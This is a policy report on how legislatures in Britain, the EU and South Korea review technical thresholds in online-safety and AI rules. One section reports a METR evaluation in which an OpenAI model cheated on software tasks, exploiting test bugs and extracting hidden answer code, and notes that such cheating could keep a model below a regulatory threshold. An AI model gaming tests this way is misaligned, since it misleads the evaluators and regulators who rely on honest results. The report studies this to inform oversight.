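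Ofcom must first consult companies, users, victims, children's representatives and technical experts, among others. It then sends a draft to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, who must put it before Parliament as soon as practicable unless the minister intends to order changes. Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, gives either House 40 days to reject the draft. If either does, Ofcom must write another; otherwise it must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later. A code therefore takes about two months to come into force after reaching Parliament, or longer if there is a parliamentary break.

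The minister can order changes to a code only on certain grounds, such as national security, public safety or public health, and cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure. After most such orders, the code needs a vote of approval from both Houses, whereas a code that comes straight from Ofcom passes by default. Ofcom can make minor amendments without consulting or going to Parliament if the minister agrees.

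The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee has repeatedly reported on these codes. In June 2026 the government presented an amendment recommending "hash-matching", which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known intimate images shared without consent. UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* (2026) describes the changes as technical but draws them to the attention of the House. The committee's *7th Report* (2026), published on July 2, does the same for another set of amendments.

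### The 2025 dispute over thresholds

The most serious disagreement was about a threshold. The Online Safety Act puts extra duties on services in three categories, with the most duties in Category 1. Category 1 services must, for example, enforce their own terms of service and give adults tools to avoid some kinds of harmful content. The Act requires the minister to define the categories by regulation, after advice from Ofcom.

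Ofcom recommended placing a service in Category 1 if it had a system for recommending content and more than 34 million British users. The threshold would fall to 7 million if the service also let users forward or share other people's posts. The government accepted the advice and put draft regulations before Parliament in December 2024.

Critics objected that both tests depended on size, so a small forum that encouraged suicide could never qualify, however dangerous it was, while Wikipedia might. Defining a frontier model by 10^26 operations is open to a similar objection, because it also uses something easy to count as a substitute for danger.

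Parliament had already debated this point in July 2023, when Baroness Morgan of Cotes persuaded the Lords to change one word of the bill, from "and" to "or", so that a service could qualify through either its size or its features. The government of the day accepted the change. Ofcom later considered a test based on features alone but rejected it because it found in its research that content spread further on services with more users.

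A Commons committee debated the draft on February 4, 2025. According to Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the minister, Feryal Clark, said that the Secretary of State lacked the power to include small but risky services. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former attorney general, replied that the Act required the minister to consider how user numbers affected the spread of content but did not make user numbers the only test. Kirsty Blackman, a Scottish National Party member who had worked on the original bill, interpreted the Act the same way. Neither could vote because neither belonged to the committee, which had been set up for this one debate. The committee agreed to the motion, and the full Commons approved the regulations by 320 votes to 178 on February 12, according to Beyond the Vote's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025).

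In the Lords on February 24, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed amending the motion to approve the regulations so that it expressed regret and called on the government to withdraw them and redefine Category 1. The Lords minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, gave a different explanation from Clark's, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). She accepted that the Act allowed a threshold without user numbers, but said the government had not found a workable one and that a test based on features risked catching hundreds of small, harmless services. She added that every service, whatever its size, still had to deal with illegal content.

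Peers passed the regret amendment by 86 votes to 55, defeating the government, and then approved the regulations unchanged. The thresholds came into force three days later, on February 27, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025).

Peers could have rejected the regulations, but they could not change the text, so rejecting them would also have stopped the new duties for large platforms that nearly everyone wanted. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who supported the amendment, said he could see the temptation to reject them.

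The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments had considered the thresholds before the debate, and Jones mentioned this when she defended them as lawful. The committee's remit did not cover whether user numbers were a good measure of risk. This limit helps make such a committee credible, because members who disagree about how strictly to regulate can still agree that a minister has exceeded the powers in the statute. Ministers also have reason to correct a legal error before someone challenges it in court. They give less weight to votes on policy, which they can dismiss as coming from their usual opponents.

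The Lords vote largely followed party lines. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) lists 53 Labour peers voting with the government against the amendment and three voting for it. All 50 Liberal Democrats and all 16 Conservatives who voted supported it, but so did all 12 independent crossbenchers who voted. Several speakers had worked on the original bill for months, so party alone doesn't explain their objections.

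The debate did clarify the government's reasons. In a letter to the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron on March 3, Jones (2025) confirmed that the Act permitted a threshold based on features. She wrote that the minister had explored this option and rejected it because of the risk to small services, legal limits on letting coroners or Ofcom decide which services to include, and the wish to avoid delay. Critics no longer had to argue that the minister had the power to adopt such a test and could focus on whether a workable one existed.

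Earlier scrutiny might have been more useful. In 2023 the government promised to show draft online safety rules to the specialist committees of both Houses, where possible, before formally presenting them. Stevenson complained that the committees had received only three days' notice of the thresholds. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) records that a peer was still asking in a later debate when the department would begin to honor the promise.

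The chamber scrutinised Ofcom's codes on protecting children even less effectively. Ofcom submitted its final drafts on April 24, 2025, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *25th Report* (2025) drew them to the attention of the House on May 15. Clement-Jones proposed another motion of regret that month, citing gaps in the rules and a failure to respond to victims' groups, according to Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2025). The codes took effect on July 25, but the Lords did not debate his motion until October 30.

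In that debate Lord Russell of Liverpool, a member of the scrutiny committee, said he was uncomfortable criticizing Ofcom "without necessarily being in full receipt of the facts". He wanted a permanent joint committee that could talk to the regulator regularly, and in private when necessary. Jones had told Kidron in March that the idea had merit but might duplicate the work of existing committees.

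## Review rights over AI thresholds in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the amount of training computation that brings a model under the strictest rules. Either the directly elected European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can veto the change. A parliamentary committee can prepare an objection, but only the whole Parliament can adopt it. The veto does not cover the code of practice, guidelines and technical standards that contain much of the practical detail. South Korea's government sets a safety threshold by decree, and legislators there can ask the government to reconsider the threshold but cannot block it.

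### The presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

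A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The threshold is therefore less decisive than in the American state laws, which do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A badly chosen threshold does less damage in Europe if the Commission is willing to correct for it model by model.

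The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that training one costs tens of millions of euros. Because the most advanced models keep changing, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a rule made under powers granted by a law to amend or supplement less essential parts of that law. The Commission can also add benchmarks of what models can do, and Article 52 lets it revise the criteria for designating individual models.

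### Pressure to change the threshold

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025.

The technical case for a higher threshold is mixed. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, said that many models had probably passed the current threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The official also said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Benchmarks could help with both problems, but someone would have to decide which benchmarks measure danger and what score is too high.

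In February 2026 an internal Commission document set out which parts of the AI Act to work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computing threshold among the priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the items the Commission had put aside included the criteria for designating individual models. If the Commission raised the threshold before updating those criteria, it would have to rely more on designation under the original criteria.

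Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass the old one within months. The version of the Act in force on July 27, 2026 still used 10^25, so Parliament has never had to decide whether to veto a change to the threshold.

### How an objection works

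The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state before it adopts a delegated act, and must notify Parliament and the Council as soon as it adopts one. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

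Parliament can object by an absolute majority and the Council by a qualified majority, according to Kaeding and Stack (2016) in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*. An absolute majority in Parliament is 361 votes when all 720 seats are filled, however many members attend. The Council's qualified majority depends on the number of countries in favor and their share of the EU's population. Either institution can object without the other's agreement.

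A committee can draft a motion that explains the objection and asks the Commission for a revised act. Political groups can also submit motions. In November 2025 Parliament voted on rival motions against a new definition of prohibited weapons, including one from The Left and one from the Socialists and Democrats. These two failed, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025).

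Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. Any delegated act already in force would stay in force, but later changes would need ordinary legislation. If neither revokes it, the power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024 and renews automatically for further five-year periods unless either institution opposes the extension.

### If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26

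Suppose the Commission decides that the 10^25 threshold now covers too many ordinary models. It drafts a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26 and adds a list of benchmarks for judging capabilities. National experts then meet to discuss the draft. A 2016 agreement between the EU institutions lets Parliament's experts attend these meetings, so its staff could learn about the plan before the formal review period begins.

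The Commission adopts the act on February 1, 2027 and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Parliament refers it to the internal market and civil liberties committees, which handled the AI Act together. Their members hear from the AI Office, developers and safety researchers. Some object that the higher threshold would exempt several capable models from risk assessments before anyone has tested the new benchmarks. The committees submit a motion against the act, and Parliament extends the deadline from May 1 to August 1 to leave time for a vote.

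| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither institution objects or extends the period | The threshold rises to 10^26 after May 1 |
| Both say in March that they have no objection | It can rise in March |
| Parliament extends the period, then votes 350 to 250 for an objection in June | The objection fails by 11 votes, and the threshold rises after August 1 |
| Parliament votes 365 to 290 for an objection in June | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
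| The Council objects by a qualified majority, but Parliament does not | The threshold stays at 10^25 |

The third row shows the effect of requiring an absolute majority. A motion can win by 100 votes and still fail, because absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. An extension gives supporters time to find the missing votes. Denys reports in *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen* that Parliament obtained an extension in an earlier dispute over low-carbon hydrogen rules so that members could vote on an objection.

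As in Britain, members could not amend the text, so a successful objection would also block the new benchmarks, even if every member supported them.

### Two objections about other thresholds

Parliament has blocked technical thresholds in other fields. In July 2026 it objected to a delegated act that would have stopped soybean-based biodiesel from counting toward the EU's renewable energy targets by 2030. Under EU rules, a crop is high-risk if more than 10% of the growth in its planted area is on land that stores a lot of carbon. The Commission's 2019 report put the share for soybeans at 8%, using data since 2008. The Commission later measured from 2014 and added soybeans to the high-risk list.

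The European Parliament's resolution *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) argued that the existing rules required data from 2008, which any legislator could check by reading the rules. It also argued that the Commission had overlooked double cropping, in which farmers grow soybeans as a second crop on land already in use. This was a stronger technical criticism, but members offered no corrected figure and said only that soybeans would "most likely" stay below 10% on the old baseline.

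The resolution also included economic arguments that biodiesel producers could lose up to €1.3 billion and that Europe would import more animal feed. Those are proper subjects for elected members, but they don't help answer whether soybeans cause deforestation. Parliament passed the objection by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use*. The vote blocked the whole act, including restrictions on palm oil that Parliament supported.

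In 2024 members of the European Parliament used an expert body's advice to oppose a threshold for nanomaterials in food. The Commission wanted to exclude an ingredient from the definition if less than 50% of its particles were smaller than 100 nanometers. The European Food Safety Authority had advised considering a lower figure, such as 10%, because of uncertainty about safety. Parliament objected by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions, according to the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack. Because of the advice, members did not have to work out the right percentage themselves. The scientific panel could give them similar help on AI if it published its own view of a proposed threshold.

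Such objections are rare. Kaeding and Stack counted 13 vetoes by Parliament between 2006 and 2016, less than 0.8% of the measures it received, and 14 by the Council, or 0.2%. As in Illinois, the threat of a veto may matter more than its use. They argue that the threat works mainly in private negotiations, and ask whether such negotiations make it easier for interest groups to win concessions through legislators.

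### The 2016 votes on investment products and car emissions

Two votes in 2016 are a better test of Parliament's judgment, because later events showed more about the disputed rules. The first concerned a short information sheet that sellers must give buyers of investment products such as funds and some life insurance. The three EU financial supervisors had drafted detailed standards for the sheet, including a method for estimating returns under unfavorable, moderate and favorable conditions. The Commission adopted the standards in June.

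Members objected that the method could mislead buyers. For some products that had regularly lost money, even the unfavorable estimate could show a profit. They also complained that the standards were unclear about products offering several investment options, and gave too little guidance on when a sheet must warn that a product is hard to understand. On September 14, 2016, Parliament rejected the standards by 602 votes to 4, with 12 abstentions.

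The EU then postponed the information sheets by a year, to January 2018. The Commission's revised standards added a fourth estimate, for returns under severe stress. But the basic method still relied heavily on recent performance, so it produced optimistic forecasts after several years of rising markets. Soon after the sheets came into use, regulators heard complaints that they were misleading. The EU replaced much of the method from 2023.

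Parliament had spotted a serious flaw. Members could see it without mastering the statistics, because they only had to compare a product's losses with the profit predicted on its sheet. Politics also contributed to the lopsided vote, since insurers and fund managers wanted more time too. Members were less able to tell whether the revision had fixed the method, and they let it through.

The other vote concerned diesel cars. Months after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015, the EU was preparing to test cars on the road as well as in laboratories. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometer. The Commission and national governments agreed to let new types of car emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometer in road tests from 2017 (2.1 times the limit) and 120 milligrams from 2020 (1.5 times).

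Supporters said manufacturers needed time to redesign their cars and that portable equipment measured emissions less accurately than a laboratory. Critics replied that measurement error could not justify doubling the limit. They said the Commission was relaxing a standard that Parliament and the Council had put in the law. The environment committee agreed with the critics and recommended a veto by 40 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

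On February 3, 2016, the full Parliament voted 323 to 317 against the veto, with 61 members abstaining. A narrow win would not have been enough for a veto, because the rule came under an older procedure. The European Parliament's *Rule 115* (2025) confirms that a veto under that procedure needs a majority of all members, which was then 376 of 751. Some opponents of the veto disliked the tolerances but feared that rejecting them would delay road testing, because members could not remove the tolerances and keep the tests.

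Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the rule in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to relax the limits in this way. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case, so it never decided whether the Commission had that power. The Commission had meanwhile lowered the later tolerance from 1.5 to 1.43.

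Setting the emissions tolerances involved both a measurement question and a political choice about how much pollution to accept while manufacturers adapted. Setting a coverage threshold for AI also involves both measurement and a political choice.

### What Parliament cannot veto

Besides delegated acts, the Commission uses implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. Parliament can object that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law, but the Commission only has to consider the objection, according to EU Reporter's *Getting the details right* (2016). In July 2025, for example, members voted 373 to 289 to object to an implementing act on deforestation. They could only call for its repeal, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to repeal its implementing act* reported.

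PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes a draft implementing act that sets out how the Commission would investigate frontier developers, including its access to model weights and source code. Under the AI Act, fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might reasonably worry more about the investigation procedure than about a change in the threshold, but Parliament has less power over the procedure than over the threshold.

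Parliament does not vote on the Commission's guidelines. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models on July 18, 2025, partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden of the Act, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This fraction works much like a threshold, and the Commission could change it without facing an objection, but the guidelines are not binding and a court could interpret the Act differently.

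The general-purpose AI code of practice is more important for everyday compliance. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that developers can use it to demonstrate compliance, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. Its safety and security chapter describes how developers of the most advanced models should assess risks and what their frontier AI frameworks should include.

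Parliament had no vote on the code, so members tried to influence it by other means. A joint working group of the internal market and civil liberties committees monitors how the Commission carries out the Act. In March 2025 several members who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about the code's third draft. The draft listed threats to fundamental rights and democracy among the risks that developers could choose whether to consider. The members called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow the law through a code.

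The final version requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But it names only four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The members got part of what they wanted, but civil society groups had made similar complaints, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved. Members could compare the draft with the law they had passed without technical training.

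### Formal objections to technical standards

Technical standards could eventually replace much of the code of practice. European standards bodies, which are private organizations, write them at the Commission's request. A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and a developer that follows it is then presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the code does not provide this presumption.

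Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, gives Parliament and member states a right to object if they consider that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The objector must send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission then consults a committee of national representatives or other experts in the field before deciding whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

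This right lets Parliament start a review but not control the result. It also requires more work from members than an ordinary veto does. If a standard let developers pass a test for biological risk with a short set of multiple-choice questions, for example, Parliament would have to explain why those questions could not show whether developers had met the law's requirements. Members would probably need help from outside scientists.

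The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, so Parliament has none to examine yet. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act came out that month and covers quality management by organizations that provide AI systems.

| Instrument | What Parliament can do | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, such as a new computing threshold | Object for any reason, with an absolute majority | Parliament or the Council, if either objects |
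| Implementing act, such as investigation procedures | Object that it exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law | The Commission |
| Harmonised standard | Lodge a detailed formal objection | The Commission, after consulting experts |
| Code of practice | Question officials and publish criticism | The drafters and the Commission |
| Guidelines | Question officials and publish criticism | The Commission, unless a court disagrees |

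### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training computation exceeds a level set by presidential decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which announces detailed methods for meeting these duties.

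The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European level. A system must also meet criteria, which the ministry announces, on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. These criteria let the ministry exclude a large but harmless system, which a purely numerical test would not allow. However, a dangerous system trained with less computation stays outside Article 32 until the government changes the decree.

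Under Article 98-2 of South Korea's National Assembly Act, the standing committee responsible for the subject reviews whether a decree complies with its parent statute. The government must send the committee a draft decree within 10 days of announcing it for public comment, and the final decree within 10 days of making it. If the committee concludes that the decree does not fit the statute's purpose or content, it reports to the Speaker, and the whole Assembly votes on the report.

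If the Assembly adopts the report, the government must consider it and explain any refusal to follow it. The decree stays in force in the meantime. The committee also reviews ministerial ordinances and can send its conclusions on them directly to the ministry. Ministry notices, which contain the detailed safety methods and further criteria for coverage, must also go to the committee but are not subject to its formal review.

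In 2015, legislators sought a stronger power by passing an amendment that would have let committees request changes to decrees and required ministries to act on those requests. President Park Geun-hye vetoed it, arguing that it violated the separation of powers, and an attempt to override her veto failed that July. The Assembly added the current procedure, which includes a vote by the full chamber, in 2020.

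If the government raised the threshold to 10^27, the committee would also struggle to show that the decree was unlawful, because Article 32 leaves the number entirely to the government. Members who thought 10^27 was unsafe could question the minister or pass a bill to put a lower number in the statute, though the president could veto the bill.

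## Whether legislators without expertise can judge technical standards

Legislators without technical training can judge some parts of an AI safety rule well and other parts hardly at all. South Korea's committee, for example, could compare a new computing threshold with the statute but would have little basis for saying whether the threshold was set at a safe level. Members have the most trouble deciding whether a test measures what the rule's drafters assume it measures. They can still make progress by asking how the regulator reached its conclusions, as judges do. To do this well, they need time, staff, access to the evidence, and advice from people who don't depend on the regulated companies.

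### Five questions about one rule

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete tasks a skilled person would need 40 hours to do. A committee could ask five questions about the rule.

| Question | Applied to the 40-hour rule | What members need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule within the regulator's power? | Does the parent statute allow a threshold based on what a model can do, not on computing power? | Legal advice |
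| Did the regulator follow the required procedure? | Did it publish a draft and respond to comments? | The regulator's file |
| Does the evidence support the rule? | Are models that can do 40-hour tasks more dangerous than other models? | Technical advice and time to follow the argument |
| Is the measurement valid? | Does the test really show how long a task a model can complete? | Detailed knowledge of the test |
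| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | How much danger from models below the threshold should the public tolerate? | Political judgment, once experts have described the risk |

Most reviewing committees already deal with questions of legal power and procedure, and their lawyers can handle much of that review. Elected members have the best claim to decide what risk is acceptable, because that depends on how people weigh safety against cost and useful technology. But they first need a description of the risk, and experts may not agree on one.

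In December 2025, the chair of Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses of Parliament, said that many members struggled to keep up with the pace of AI. According to the uncorrected transcript in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Sir Desmond Swayne asked two professors to rate their concern about superintelligent AI from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered 11. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, said four or five, but told members not to let his answer discourage them from listening to people who said 11.

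Another member, Lord Murray of Blidworth, asked how certain the witnesses were of their forecasts. Yampolskiy put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2030 at about 90%. Mollick replied that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two companies' systems did so. Murray needed no technical knowledge to ask his question, and the answers showed members how unreliable such forecasts can be. Members would still have to make the political choice of how cautious to be when experts disagree.

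### How a scoring choice decides whether a rule applies

A June 2026 test shows why the measurement question is harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working.

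METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the 40-hour rule apply? |
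|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The same model therefore falls either well below the threshold or well above it. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, because it might have completed the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If a legal rule used METR's standard method, cheating would lower a model's score, so a model that cheated often enough could stay below 40 hours and avoid the extra safeguards.

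A committee member who saw only a summary giving the result as 11 hours would have no reason to suspect any of this. To discover it, the member would have to ask questions like these:

- Forty hours of whose time, and how often must the model succeed? Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.
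- Does the test include any tasks that take 40 hours? According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a 40-hour result is an extrapolation.
- Did the model break the rules of the test, and how did you score those attempts?
- What result would you get if you scored them differently?
- How wide is the margin of error, and does it include 40 hours?
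- Would another set of tasks change the answer? When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.
- Could the developer have stopped you from publishing the result?

None of these questions requires a degree in computer science, but a member has to know that models can cheat on tests before asking how testers score cheating. METR explained the problem prominently in its post, but a regulator or company presenting the same result might have mentioned only one number. Any committee would benefit from routinely asking how a result would change under other reasonable methods, because the answer can expose problems that members don't know to look for.

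The answers would still not give members a correct number. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A committee could ask the regulator to state in the rule how to score cheating, what success rate counts and what happens when the margin of error includes the threshold. The last of these is partly political, because putting the burden of proof on developers when a result is uncertain would impose unnecessary duties on some of them, while putting it on the regulator would let some dangerous models escape the rule.

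### Complaints and routine inspection

Few legislators would ask seven questions about one test unless something had drawn their attention. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares "fire alarm" and "police patrol" oversight. In the first, legislators set up procedures that let other people monitor an agency and complain. In the second, they routinely examine the agency's work themselves. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that voters seldom reward routine monitoring, while responding to an alarm can make headlines.

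*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement between scholars who assume that expert agencies will mislead legislators and scholars who think oversight can prevent this. Legislators learn more from a complaint if the person making it would suffer for lying or wants the same outcome they do. A company that exaggerates the cost of an AI test may lose some credibility, but legislators often can't check the figure.

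Fire alarms are also better at exposing rules that are too strict than rules that are too weak. A developer knows right away that a new test will cost money, but if the test is too easy, the people at risk may not find out until a model causes harm. Whistleblowers and independent researchers can raise the alarm earlier, though only if they have seen evidence of the problem.

Routine inspection would avoid this bias but takes far more time. Idaho's part-time legislature reviews proposed regulations during yearly sessions that typically run 75 to 90 days, according to the Cato Institute (2024). In the same period it passes a budget, considers bills and examines the governor's appointments. Members who also review hundreds of rules have little time to study the scoring method in one of them.

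Congress oversees agencies more than critics once assumed. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that its committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often after complaints from dissatisfied groups. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. This effect is better evidence of influence than of technical judgment, because an agency can respond to pressure without improving its rule.

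### Who helps legislators respond

In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) studied what members of Congress do after someone complains about a technical rule. In late 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Industry said the limits would destroy jobs and challenged the agency's science, while health and environmental groups defended them. Hall and Miler counted the substantive comments that 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made in letters and five hearings. They also asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each member's office.

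Both sides mainly lobbied members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members. Hall and Miler argue that this is because lobbyists "subsidize" busy legislators by doing work their staff have no time for. The lobbyists said they explained research, prepared data and drafted questions for hearings. One said his coalition received "panic calls" just before hearings from staffers who needed questions for their members.

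The help made members more active. In the researchers' statistical model, an ally of industry would make about 2.5 comments against the rule with no contacts, about four after 30 contacts and more than 12 after 80. A supporter of the rule on the subcommittee went from about one comment to almost four after 30 contacts with health and environmental groups. Industry had about twice as many contacts overall and was reported at the time to have spent more than $40 million on lobbying. Campaign contributions had no clear effect once the researchers took lobbying into account.

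The study covered a single, unusually prominent dispute and relied on lobbyists' memories. It measured how much members said, not whether they were right or whether they changed the rule. But it suggests that members can sound much better informed in a technical hearing than they are. If the committee debated the 40-hour rule, a member might ask an excellent question about METR's scoring because a company or a safety group had written the question. It would still be useful to ask, but the member might not know how to judge the answer.

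### What pay, staff and time predict

Political scientists call a legislature "professional" if its members have good salaries, long sessions and plenty of staff. Most studies of professionalism are about whether it gives legislators more influence over agencies, which is easier to measure than whether legislators understand the rules.

*Oversight Capabilities in the States* (2015) used annual inspections of nursing homes to test whether state agencies follow legislators' preferences. Agencies were more active where Democrats held more seats, and the effect was stronger in more professional legislatures. This suggests that resources help legislators get the kind of enforcement they want, though it doesn't show that inspectors found more real dangers.

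Gerber, Maestas and Dometrius (2005), in *State Legislative Influence over Agency Rulemaking*, found that agency heads saw legislatures as more influential when those legislatures had stronger powers to review rules in advance. The effect was weaker in states where the governor could check the review. These findings reflect agency heads' impressions and don't show whether the legislators were well informed.

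In the most extensive study, *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, Boushey and McGrath (2016) examined how many rules agencies write. They collected about 291,000 rules proposed from 1990 to 2010, excluding Texas because it had too many to gather, and used pay as a rough measure of expertise. In 2000 dollars, legislators earned an average of $29,311 and senior executive officials $86,919. When the pay gap within a state grew by $1,000, agencies proposed slightly more than one extra rule a year. In Louisiana the gap varied by about $51,000 over the period, enough to predict almost 60 more proposed rules a year.

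Session length and spending per legislator had no clear effect on the number of rules, though Boushey and McGrath note that they could still affect the rules' content. Pay is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a well-paid lawyer in the legislature may know nothing about AI. Still, the result fits the idea that legislatures with less expertise leave more decisions to agencies. The legislatures that delegate the most technical detail may therefore be the least able to review it.

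Research on ordinary bills also suggests that careful review takes resources. Brown and Garlick (2023) found in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* that the second chamber was less likely to agree to the first chamber's bills in more professional state legislatures. They argue that members need enough time and staff to evaluate another chamber's work. However, rejecting more bills does not prove that members judged them better.

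Some legislators have technical training. Saxena reports that Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. Such a member can explain a test to colleagues, but a committee can't count on having one. Members with the relevant knowledge may also sit on a different committee from the one reviewing the standards. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered subjects from cybersecurity to teacher training.

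### Public sources of technical advice

Legislatures can pay for their own expertise. Congress did this most ambitiously through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. For each major study, it recruited a panel of outside specialists, including people from industry. When it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and had produced about 750 reports.

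In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed research on polygraphs, or lie detectors, after the Reagan administration proposed using them more widely on federal employees. The office found some evidence that polygraphs could help in investigations of specific crimes, but said the research did not establish that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. The review gave members an independent assessment of whether the test was valid and left them to decide what the law should allow.

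The office's main studies often took more than a year, and some Republicans thought it duplicated other agencies or favored Democrats. After Republicans won control of Congress, they ended its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it.

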